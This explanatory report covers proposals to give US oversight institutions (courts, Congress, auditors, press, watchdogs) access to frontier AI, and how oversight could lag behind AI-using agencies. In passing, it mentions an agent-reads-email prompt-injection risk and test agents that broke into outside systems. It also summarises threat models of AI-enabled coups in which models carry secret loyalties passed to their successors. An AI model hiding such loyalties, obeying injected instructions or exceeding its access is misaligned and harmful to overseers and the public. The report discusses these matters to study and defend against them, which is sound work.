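# Giving courts, legislatures, the press and civil society access to frontier AI

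## What does it mean to give oversight institutions frontier AI, and who proposes it?

Oversight institutions are the bodies that check those in power: legislatures, audit offices, courts, news organisations and civil-society watchdogs. They watch large companies and, above all, the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law and commands the agencies, police and armed forces. Since 2025, researchers, many of them lawyers, have proposed giving these institutions frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, including those released only to selected users. Governments and companies are adopting such systems quickly, and the researchers worry that the institutions that oversee them will fall behind. Most of this writing and its examples concern the United States.

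### What the institutions do

A legislature makes the law, decides what the government may spend and summons officials to explain themselves. In the mid-1970s a US Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and Congress then passed a law in 1978 requiring a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the country. An audit office checks how the government spends public money and reports to the legislature. In January 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the White House budget office had broken the law by withholding military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine.

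Courts decide whether an official act had a basis in law once somebody brings a case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an early example. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to police the railroads, and the commission began setting railroad rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the commission that power.

News organisations can often publish what officials would rather keep private only because an insider has talked. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list the Pentagon Papers (a secret history of the Vietnam War, leaked in 1971) and Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance disclosures among the scandals that became public solely because employees spoke up. They expect AI systems that take over such employees' work not to make such disclosures, because developers will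 design them to protect government secrets.

Watchdog groups do similar but slower work, usually from public records. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, gives the Federation of American Scientists as an example. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the federation in 1945, and it now keeps the standard public count of the world's nuclear arsenals.

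### Using AI and inspecting it

Access to use is permission to put an AI system to work on one's own tasks, as when a committee clerk has a model read through an agency's budget papers. Access to inspect is permission to examine an AI system, its logs or its maker's records. A House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan deals with inspection. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

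In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend much deeper inspection, with auditors seeing a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. They argue that a developer might need a very specific technique to hide a loyalty inside a model, and that auditors with the code and data would be much more likely to spot it.

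An institution can have access to AI tools without access to information about their developers, or the reverse. A court can subscribe to an excellent AI system without learning how the vendor trained it. An auditor who wins the right to read a developer's logs may find millions of lines and need an AI system to read them.

### Four levels of access to use

The simplest level of access is a public chat product used through a personal account. Ho and Martin (2026) explain in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that this suits judges poorly for confidential work. Users can stop the company from training on their conversations, but it may still keep them for abuse review, personalise the account and later change its terms. Reporters with leaked files have the same problem.

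A secure institutional licence gives an institution similar models under a contract it has negotiated. Ho and Martin say a court's contract should bar the vendor from training on the court's material or retaining its data, limit which of the vendor's staff can see prompts, and require notice when the model changes. Judges can also use AI features from a familiar supplier, inside the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, though Ho and Martin found these weaker than general-purpose models on several research tasks.

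An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with tools and files, while a chat interface only answers questions. Ho and Martin asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to examine a federal rule change that had drawn 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes it found the docket, worked through more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a memorandum with citations. But it retrieved only the top ten results of each search, which a judge reading the memorandum could easily miss. The material it used was all public. Connecting an agent to an institution's own files, such as sealed evidence or interview notes, would make it more useful but also make a leak or an error more harmful.

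The highest level is access to a model that the public does not yet have, or has only with safeguards that refuse certain requests. Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known case. According to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, the company called it too dangerous for public release and took it to the Trump administration on 7 April 2026. At the start of June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Forethought's post says the order gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

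None of these accounts describes an equivalent arrangement for the overseers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) quotes a New York Times report on one option under discussion in May, which would have put the review of new models under the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence, all part of the executive branch. A court or newsroom that lags at this level would need somebody's permission to catch up, whereas at the lower levels it can do so with money and a decent contract.

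### The proposals and what drives them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the danger of an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of the many people such a seizure used to need. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. In Forethought's report the three authors name three risk factors that would weaken this protection:

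1. Singular loyalty. AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants, and they obey one leader or a small circle.
2. Secret loyalties. Somebody, most likely the head of an AI company, builds systems that appear to serve the public while covertly serving him. If those systems then help to design their successors, the hidden allegiance passes down to them.
3. Exclusive access. A few executives or officials hold the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and nobody else has anything comparable.

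Sharing frontier capabilities among several parties directly addresses exclusive access, and it also bears on the other two factors. A head of state with sole use of superior strategic advice could plan how to bring loyal AI into the army. A chief executive could likewise hide loyalties that no outsider's tools would find, if no one else had AI researchers as good.

Davidson made the argument more plainly in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, and the courts, legislators and rivals who oppose him often win some of these disputes. In Venezuela, Davidson's main example, the future autocrat spent time in jail before he won office. A leader who had powerful AI and could deny it to his opponents would have a large advantage in such a struggle. On this account, parliaments and courts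 need AI to resist a better-equipped leader.

In the report, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, on terms that vary with how dangerous each capability is. They also want technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They name auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of the executive and the legislature as recipients of dangerous capabilities. Journalists and civil-society groups are not on that list, but Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share information with them where possible.

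The argument also depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills a coup requires, which in April 2025 the authors called plausible within five or ten years. They concede that a determined leader could remove many of the protections, but reply that some, such as the terms of a supply contract, cannot be changed by one side alone, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they see an opening. Much of the case for acting early depends on this second point, which is a conjecture about human motives.

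Other writers arrive at a similar remedy without assuming superhuman AI. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI tools available now or within a few years are enough to concentrate power in the presidency. With O'Keefe and colleagues, he later suggested that preserving the constitutional balance may require Congress, and especially the judiciary, to gain AI capabilities faster than they otherwise would. They pose this as a research question and don't propose a budget or design.

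Forethought's 2026 post has the longest list of concrete requests. For lawmakers and judges, it recommends training, custom tools and visiting technical experts. It also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress closed in 1995, strengthening the GAO's ability to audit AI in national security, and funding technology that lets AI systems check the records other AI systems leave behind. For civil society, it proposes a public tracker of government AI use, systematic requests for official documents and tools for private communication. The proposals are meant to guard against threats ranging from the everyday weakening of checks and balances to an outright coup. The post describes the civil society projects as easy to start but uncertain in effect, particularly where the most worrying uses are classified.

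Caputo argues that the problem began long before AI. Governments need technical sophistication to deal with complicated problems, but that sophistication makes their decisions too hard for judges, legislators and voters to understand. He calls this the capability-accountability trap. Such decisions lack scrutability, his term for how easily the people who must review an official action can understand it and see who is responsible. Because courts could not judge whether an agency's science was sound, they have instead checked its procedure, asking whether it kept a record and answered objections. The paperwork then grew until it became an obstacle itself. A recent revision of one American air-quality limit took three years to change a single number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

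Caputo argues that AI could make the records behind regulations easier to understand. Congressional staff could ask questions about a regulation's record in ordinary language and see, for instance, how the balance of costs and benefits changes under a different assumption about future harms. Members of the public could ask a chatbot, tied to the same record, how a rule affects them. The agency would run that chatbot and might slant its answers, so Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives fairly and have an independent body sample the answers.

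Ho and Martin have the most modest aim, which is to make judges competent to deal with AI. Lawyers and litigants already use it, so judges will have to rule on evidence and arguments that it helped to produce, and they can hardly do that well if they have never seen an agent fail. Ho and Martin propose a secure test environment, run by the judiciary, in which judges and staff compare leading models. They leave open which legal tasks, if any, AI should eventually perform.

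All these authors treat the overseers' limited ability to see and understand as a weakness that better tools could reduce. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) instead proposes that Congress use its legal power to forbid executive use of AI in certain high-risk areas until Congress has approved a detailed proposal from the president. The two approaches could work together, since members of Congress would need some way to understand the proposals they were voting on.

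The proposals disagree more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Caputo wants executive agencies to use more AI because he thinks they are failing at their work. In Forethought's post, AI that removes the friction of a large bureaucracy is part of the danger, although slower adoption is also a real cost. The proposals' different aims also imply different standards of success. Last year's model on a good contract is enough to teach judges how AI behaves, but a model a generation behind gives an overseer very little help in keeping a president or chief executive from out-planning everyone else.

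### Three risks that pull against each other

This debate involves three dangers. Misuse means people using AI for harmful, unlawful or power-grabbing ends. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. Concentration of power means a few people gaining control that nobody else can check. Preventing one does not prevent the others. Forethought's post points out that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic if it loyally served the leader of a coup.

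Letting more institutions use frontier AI works against concentration of power, but it can make misuse more likely. Each newsroom or committee office that has a model capable of finding software flaws is another place where a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee might steal it. Davidson and his co-authors compare the two dangers in Forethought's coup report and advise most strongly against leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor. They warn that withholding it from everyone works only if nobody can get round the safeguards, since the one person who did so would hold it alone.

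Giving oversight institutions frontier AI could either reduce or increase the risks from misalignment. Where several developers have models of similar strength, institutions can use one company's system to monitor another's, which limits the harm a single faulty or secretly loyal system can do. But if a court, a Senate committee and the department they examine all depend on the same vendor's model, a hidden defect affects all three at once.

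The difficulty of the trade-off depends largely on the level of access. A court that licenses a model already on public sale adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because a criminal can buy the same model. The court's main concerns are confidentiality and error. The trade-off is real for early and less restricted models, which matter most to people who fear a coup.

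## Why might oversight fall behind governments and companies that use AI?

Early, less restricted models carry the most risk, so anyone who wants overseers to have them must show that overseers need them. The usual reason is oversight lag, the growing gap between what AI-using governments or companies do and what their overseers can examine. The argument makes four claims:

1. AI lets agencies and companies take more decisions, and more complicated ones, without hiring more people.
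2. Reviewing those decisions still takes up the time of a small number of people.
3. AI systems replace some of the officials who might have refused an order, delayed it or told a reporter about it.
4. Overseers get the tools later than the organisations they oversee.

Oversight can fall behind simply because governments and companies use AI to make more decisions while overseers have the same number of hours to review them. Replacing officials who might refuse orders with AI also removes a check that works even when nobody reviews the decisions. Overseers might keep up if they adopted AI as early as agencies do, so timing matters a good deal.

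### An illustration with numbers

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and its overseer reviews 2,000 of them, or 20%. Each review takes ten hours, so the overseer spends 20,000 hours a year on reviews, roughly the working time of ten people. The agency then adopts AI and makes 100,000 decisions a year. If the overseer still reviews only 2,000, its coverage falls to 2%. To get back to 20% by hiring, it would need about 100 people.

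Now suppose the overseer uses AI as well. Five of the ten hours per review go to finding and reading documents, which AI can do, and five go to work it can't speed up, such as interviewing officials and deciding what to conclude. Even if the AI reads instantly, each review still takes five hours, so the overseer can at most double its output to 4,000 reviews, or 4% of the decisions. If AI can take over nine of the ten hours, output can rise at most tenfold, to 20,000 reviews, which would bring coverage back to 20%.

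The general rule is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that splitting work among many processors helps only with the part of the work that one can split. If *p* is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). The overseer's new coverage is its old coverage, multiplied by this speed-up and divided by the growth in decisions. With tenfold growth from a starting point of 20%, the results are:

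| Share of review work AI can speed up | Coverage if AI does that share 10 times faster | Coverage if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% | 4% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 8% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 13.8% | 40% |

The example assumes that each decision takes as long to review as before. Human reviewers may have to spend more time on each one if AI-assisted decisions come with longer records and rely on more elaborate models. They also need time to check the AI's summaries.

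How much of the work AI can speed up probably depends on the type of decision. Caputo divides official decisions into three kinds. Some, such as those on disability benefits and licences, apply fairly fixed criteria to individual cases, and AI could do much of the checking. For technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, AI can make the record quicker to read but can't settle the scientific uncertainty. Other decisions are mainly about values, such as how much privacy to trade for security in surveillance, and Caputo thinks AI should set out the choice and leave people to make it. If he is right, overseers would keep up best with routine decisions and worst with the politically serious ones.

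### Officials who refuse

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to lift martial law. According to Forethought's post, some military commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. No court or committee could have reviewed those orders in time.

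Bureaucratic friction is a more everyday restraint on governments, and AI can remove some of it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that one agency in the US health department has two AI tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Staff could do that search by hand, but far more slowly. A president is entitled to have lawful orders carried out, and the same kind of tool would serve a president with the opposite policy. But removing this friction also removes a delay on unlawful orders.

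Friction isn't a reliable safeguard, since officials have often obeyed terrible orders and obstructed proper ones. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse improper orders. In a post, Forethought proposes that models in government use should at least not help to stage a coup, though it says the line is hard to draw without making them refuse too much. But whoever controls a model may be able to change its trained refusals everywhere at once, whereas the South Korean commanders each had to be persuaded separately.

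### What the US government reports about its AI

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. Donald Trump ordered this at the end of his first term, and Congress later wrote it into law. The 2025 inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. The two outlets evidently used different counts for 2024.

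By Caputo's count, 445 of the uses are high-impact, or about 12%. OMB requires agencies to follow minimum risk-management practices for these uses because they could significantly affect the public. Most are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed by the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Energy.

These totals are a poor measure of how many decisions AI is speeding up, since one entry could affect a handful of staff or millions of claimants. About half of the entries, 1,818, are in use or in trials, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started listing research projects that it used to leave out.

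The inventory also understates the government's use of AI in other ways. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't contribute to it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products instead of reporting each use, unless the use is high-impact. Yet these products may account for much of the change in daily work. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

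FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department said its list of AI uses is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share. Even so, the FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50, and nine of them are high-impact, including uses of facial recognition.

Agencies also decide which of their own AI uses count as high-impact. The test is whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventory at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test, and she called the definition extremely narrow. An official who only glances at a system's recommendation before signing could still say that the decision was his own. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's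 AI policy, noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about how it manages AI risks than it did a year earlier.

The inventory is decent evidence that agencies are adopting AI, but it doesn't reliably show how much more they are doing with it. It is weakest on defence and intelligence, where overseers already have the most trouble finding out what is happening.

Companies have no duty to publish anything like it, and the argument about them depends more on incentives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to rivals that hand more control to AI. Caputo worries that agencies will regulate companies whose tools they can't match. Congress oversees those agencies in turn, and if it slowed an agency's use of AI so that congressional staff could keep up, the agency might fall further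 behind the companies it regulates.

The Committee on House Administration, which manages the US House of Representatives' internal affairs, reported in December 2024 that Congress's technology has historically lagged behind the executive's. It warned that without concerted action, the lag would increasingly affect the ability of House staff to carry out oversight. But the committee also thought AI could "equalize" a small Congress with the vast agencies it oversees. Smaller institutions may gain more from a tool that does the work of many staff, provided they get it. Legal standards can lag as well. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that agencies increasingly rely on AI to interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on giving reasons and on judicial review still assume that a human official made the decision.

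### The capability-accountability trap since 1887

Oversight lagged long before AI, and Caputo traces his capability-accountability trap back to the railways. Between 1850 and 1890, American track in operation grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles. When a train crash near Boston killed 29 people in 1871, investigators found that the railway company had broken no law. Legislatures and courts could not work out what a fair freight rate was, so some states, and then Congress in 1887, gave the job to expert commissions.

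After the federal commission lost in the Supreme Court in 1897, Congress explicitly gave it the power to set rates. The courts then stopped judging whether a rate was right, and by 1913 the Supreme Court was asking whether the commission had enough evidence on its record and had followed a fair procedure.

Something similar happened in the 1930s. The new Social Security system used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months, and farm officials set crop quotas from national statistics that individual farmers could not easily challenge. Congress responded in 1946 with the Administrative Procedure Act, which required agencies to follow set procedures and let courts review their decisions. By the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency was basing rules on computer models of how pollution spreads. While the Supreme Court was deciding a case about such rules in 1984, Justice John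 Paul Stevens reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The court ruled that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and it overturned that ruling in 2024.

In Caputo's account, overseers at each stage relied on clear rules about who decides, records that give reasons, and compulsory disclosure. These kept officials within the law to some extent, which suggests that better tools are only one way to respond when oversight falls behind.

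Recent history also fits poorly with the argument that oversight will fall behind, because Caputo does not think government has been advancing quickly. Between 1990 and 2023 the share of Americans using the internet rose from under 1% to 93%, but agencies mostly moved their forms and files online. During the pandemic, states searched for programmers who knew COBOL, a decades-old computer language, to repair unemployment systems that had crashed. In Caputo's view, procedure has reduced both the government's ability to act and its accountability. He thinks AI may break this pattern but mentions reports of failed purchases and poor integration.

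The parts of government that matter most to people who fear a coup may not be slow to adopt AI, which would give overseers less time to prepare. Forethought's post cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was already involved in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the military engagement with Iran.

### Is AI work easier to audit?

Officials can make decisions without writing anything down, but an AI agent usually leaves a written record as it works, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and often some of its reasoning. Forethought argues in a post that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans" because other AI systems can read these records and flag anything suspicious.

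If that is right, the illustration above is too pessimistic. The overseer's AI could read the records of all 100,000 decisions and pass on only the doubtful ones. Oversight would then be limited by the number of warnings people can follow up. With 20,000 hours a year and ten hours for each case, the overseer can investigate 2,000 warnings a year. If the AI flagged 5% of the decisions, 3,000 of the 5,000 warnings would go uninvestigated, so the AI would need to rank them well.

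Oversight depends on somebody keeping records and on the overseer being able to get them. Government contracts often require the AI company to retain no data, so the company may have no records to provide. Forethought's post proposes a legal duty to log the government's AI use comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records, which suggests that agencies don't already do this reliably. Much military and intelligence work is also secret.

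Records of what an AI system did are also more useful than records of why it did it. Caputo writes that an AI system's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the model that people currently can't interpret. The explanation it writes for a rejected claimant may be a justification made up afterwards. He adds that human officials do this too, and that courts can't see inside their heads either. AI decisions are therefore easier to check than human ones on who approved a payment and on what documents, but the two are much closer on motive. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could meaningfully review complex AI decisions, and they expect any review to need more AI.

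### Is a sample enough?

An overseer can estimate an agency's error rate by checking a random sample of its decisions. If 5% of the decisions contain a mistake, a sample of 2,000 out of 10,000 gives the error rate to within about 0.85 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100,000 decisions, a sample of the same size gives it to within about 0.95 points, so a tenfold increase in decisions makes almost no difference to this kind of oversight.

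Caputo makes a similar argument about benefits and other mass decisions, where sampling can reveal rates of error and bias. He thinks AI could make these decisions easier to correct. When a court overturns a decision by one of thousands of officials, the others carry on as before. If a single AI system handles all the cases, an order to fix it changes every later decision. But a fault in that system also affects every case until somebody notices.

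Sampling is much worse at finding a few deliberate abuses. If officials refuse ten licences in a year to punish political opponents, an overseer that checks 20% of decisions at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If its coverage falls to 2%, the chance drops to 18%. If AI then speeds up half of the work, the overseer can check at most 4% of decisions, which gives it about a 34% chance of picking one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the abuse.

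Political scientists distinguish police-patrol oversight, in which Congress goes looking for problems, from fire-alarm oversight, in which it waits for affected groups to complain. Congress mostly waits for complaints, and courts hear only the cases that people bring. A political opponent who loses a licence will probably complain, so in that case the share of decisions that overseers check hardly matters. It matters much more when the victims don't know what has happened, as with secret surveillance, or can't afford to complain. Caputo notes that the groups best able to raise the alarm are those with the money to watch agencies all the time.

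### The longer run

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that governments and economies need people's work, taxes and military service, and the paper suggests this may matter more. If AI supplied most of the labour and most of the tax revenue, a state would have less reason to look after its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil income, which can ignore their populations more easily than states that depend on ordinary taxpayers.

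Oversight could fall behind without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI to compete with one another and to run services better, and this might at first reduce crime and petty corruption. Elections and oversight boards would continue, but elected officials and board members would struggle to control the many AI systems that carried out policy.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that institutions will keep one another in check. First, influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Second, using one institution to restrain another can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that supports people who lost their jobs to AI also gains power over them. Third, every institution has the same incentives to hand work to AI. This matters for proposals to give overseers AI, because a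 court that adopts AI to keep up with an agency's AI may remain able to check the agency while the people in both understand less of what is happening.

There are good reasons to doubt this argument. It depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all mental work, and on institutions handing over control as well as tasks. Its evidence is mostly historical comparison and reasoning about incentives. Some rich democracies don't fit the oil comparison. Norway, for example, has enormous oil revenues and remains firmly democratic, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and still have great political influence in many countries, though their states depend on other people's work.

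Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because countries that accept them may lose out to countries that don't. They suggest that researchers could detect the process by tracking how complicated legislation has become, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do.

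## What AI do legislatures have, and does it help them check the executive?

The US Congress is the easiest place to examine the claim that overseers get AI later than the organisations they oversee. Both chambers now let staff use chatbots for official work, though the Senate still bars AI agents. An exact comparison with the executive is difficult because federal agencies must publish their AI uses, while neither chamber publishes a list of the tools it has approved.

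### The Senate's rules

In 2023 the Senate let staff try three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. An October 2025 policy created two tiers of tools, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Tier 1 is for tools used with non-sensitive Senate data, and tier 2 is for tools that may handle official Senate data. In March 2026 the office of the sergeant at arms, which runs the chamber's computer systems, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT as the first tier 2 tools. It did not approve Anthropic's Claude. Copilot came with the Senate's existing Microsoft software, and each employee could also get a free licence for Gemini or ChatGPT.

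An aide can therefore give a chatbot an internal memo and ask what the memo leaves out. But the chatbot can read only what the aide puts into the prompt. The rules bar AI platforms from accessing Senate drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on their own. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* reported in September 2026 that the sergeant at arms had authorised none of the more advanced agent tools, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A Senate staffer told NPR that the chamber was vetting such tools for specific uses but gave no timetable.

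Congress has begun to expand its access to AI. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that the sergeant at arms, Jennifer Hemingway, told a subcommittee in April that her team was assessing the risks of about 40 AI tools. She also asked for $2.8 million for licences in the 2027 budget.

### Are the security reasons good ones?

The Senate Rules Committee, which oversees the sergeant at arms, told NPR that the policies safeguard constitutionally protected Senate data and impose stronger security and contract terms on suppliers. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, agrees that tools able to send data elsewhere are a significant risk, but says the same of email and Google documents. He thinks approval is slow more because people will blame the sergeant at arms if something goes wrong, which gives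 the sergeant a reason to hold most things back. Schuman expects Senate leaders could speed up approval just by asking.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, calls the security arguments largely a pretext. He points out that Fortune 500 companies use these tools successfully with sensitive customer data.

Kovacevich's comparison is weaker than it looks because a Senate committee's files may name a whistleblower inside the agency it is investigating, and a refund or credit monitoring can't undo that leak. Agents also add a risk that chatbots mostly lack. An agent that reads email will read messages from strangers, who can include instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them and forward confidential files. Congressional offices receive a lot of mail from strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had broken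 into outside systems during tests. Schuman's explanation is harder to dismiss because it accounts for slowness even where the risk is small.

The restrictions also weaken security because some staff go around them. Senator Bernie Moreno said in September that his office had an AI "staffer" called Albert that did research, and complained that Senate rules stopped him from connecting outside systems. His office did not tell NPR what runs Albert or whether it complies with the rules.

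### The House approves uses as well as tools

The House's chief administrative officer has conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro. The House's 2024 AI policy also requires offices to submit proposed uses for approval, and House officials judge those uses by risk. The Committee on House Administration says this let the House approve some uses quickly, such as AI that supplements assistive technology, and ban others, such as deepfakes made without the owner's permission.

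Congress's rules on AI use have loosened. Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency* reproduces early guidance that forbade offices from sharing even draft speeches or bills with AI tools. According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), the guidance now forbids staff from entering sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into AI tools, or using them to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Staff can be fired for breaking the rules, but most said they didn't know them, and nobody the Post interviewed knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone.

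The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and offered them to offices from January 2026. By August staff were using about half of them. Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party, politician or political group. That is a sensible safeguard in a shared system, but it might hinder an aide preparing hostile questions for a cabinet secretary.

The most detailed account of the delays is *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, gave to Congress in March 2026. Every new tool goes through the same security review whatever its risk, reviews often take more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal reply. AI companies release meaningful updates every few months, so the House can approve a product that its maker has already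 replaced. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire reviewers and match the depth of each review to the risk, and $1 million for a six-person office to train staff. Her foundation trains congressional staff, so it has a stake in the subject, but AEI, a Washington think tank, also describes staff who have approved tools and little instruction in using them.

### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into AI companies, surveillance and the government's own technology. The party has not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming chairs oppose one because it would take work from their committees.

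The midterm elections change Congress's need for oversight tools more than the supply of them. In the preceding Congress, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, so the majority had less reason to investigate the administration. The new majority will be too small to override a veto, which makes investigation and control of spending its main instruments, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Committee chairs control hearings, document requests, subpoenas and referrals to the GAO. Jones Walker expects them to use these powers early, and the likely subjects it lists include agencies' decisions about which of their AI uses count as high-impact. These inquiries would give staff far more documents to read.

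The rules the US House adopted in January 2025, reprinted in Harris's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, directed its officers to continue bringing AI into the chamber's work. One clause calls for "AI-driven tools to support effective oversight", but the tools it describes are for drafting, analysing and comparing legislative texts. Comparing versions of a bill helps lawmakers, but it doesn't show them how an agency spent its money.

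That directive covers only the Congress that ends in January, so the new majority must renew it, rewrite it or let it lapse. At the end of November the House Rules Committee still listed the old rules on its website. The next rules package may appear very late. First Branch Forecast's *Republicans Propose Rules for the 119th Congress* notes that the Republicans published the last one only 48 hours before the House was due to consider it. Outside groups have proposed changes, but the eight recommendations in BPC Action's *Improving Government Operability and Fiscal Responsibility* concern scheduling, committee powers and budgeting, and none mentions AI.

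### Which tasks check the executive?

Congressional staff use AI most visibly for communication, including writing speeches and press releases, sorting mail and looking up reporters. These tasks help a member get re-elected and may free time for other work, but they don't check the executive.

| Task | Does it check the executive? | Reported use of AI | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
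| Speeches, press releases, replies to constituents | No | Common in both chambers | One aide's estimate of hours saved |
| Sorting constituents' complaints | Sometimes | Some offices sort mail with AI | No measurements |
| Reading agency reports and budgets | Yes | General research and summaries | No measurements |
| Preparing hearings | Yes | Suggested witnesses and questions | One aide's description |
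| Checking testimony against records | Yes | No clear example in Congress | None |
| Auditing programmes | Yes | Procurement screening in Brazil | Totals for flagged tenders, with no comparison group |

The best figure for time saved in Congress comes from Sydney Broome, a press secretary who uses AI for tasks such as finding reporters' contact details. She told The Washington Post that it saves her three or four hours a week. The closest example to oversight is an appropriations subcommittee that, according to an aide, used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write lawmakers' questions. The aide did not say whether the questions were better or whether an official revealed anything in reply. Even well-written questions can be generic, since a model that has seen only public material will tend to produce questions the official expects.

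Constituents' complaints matter to oversight because forty letters about the same late payments may be the first sign that a benefits system has failed. AI is good at grouping letters like these, but the House forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot. Staff would have to remove the names and case details first, which takes much of the time the AI was meant to save.

Spending records suggest that members' own offices have been the main buyers of AI in the House. POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched the House's accounts and found $71,000 of spending on AI applications in the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Over the five quarters it examined, the total was $156,700. Members' offices, which handle speeches and mail, spent about two thirds of this, while committees, which do most of the formal oversight, spent about $34,000, or 22%.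 These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out Copilot, which the House buys centrally and committees may use heavily.

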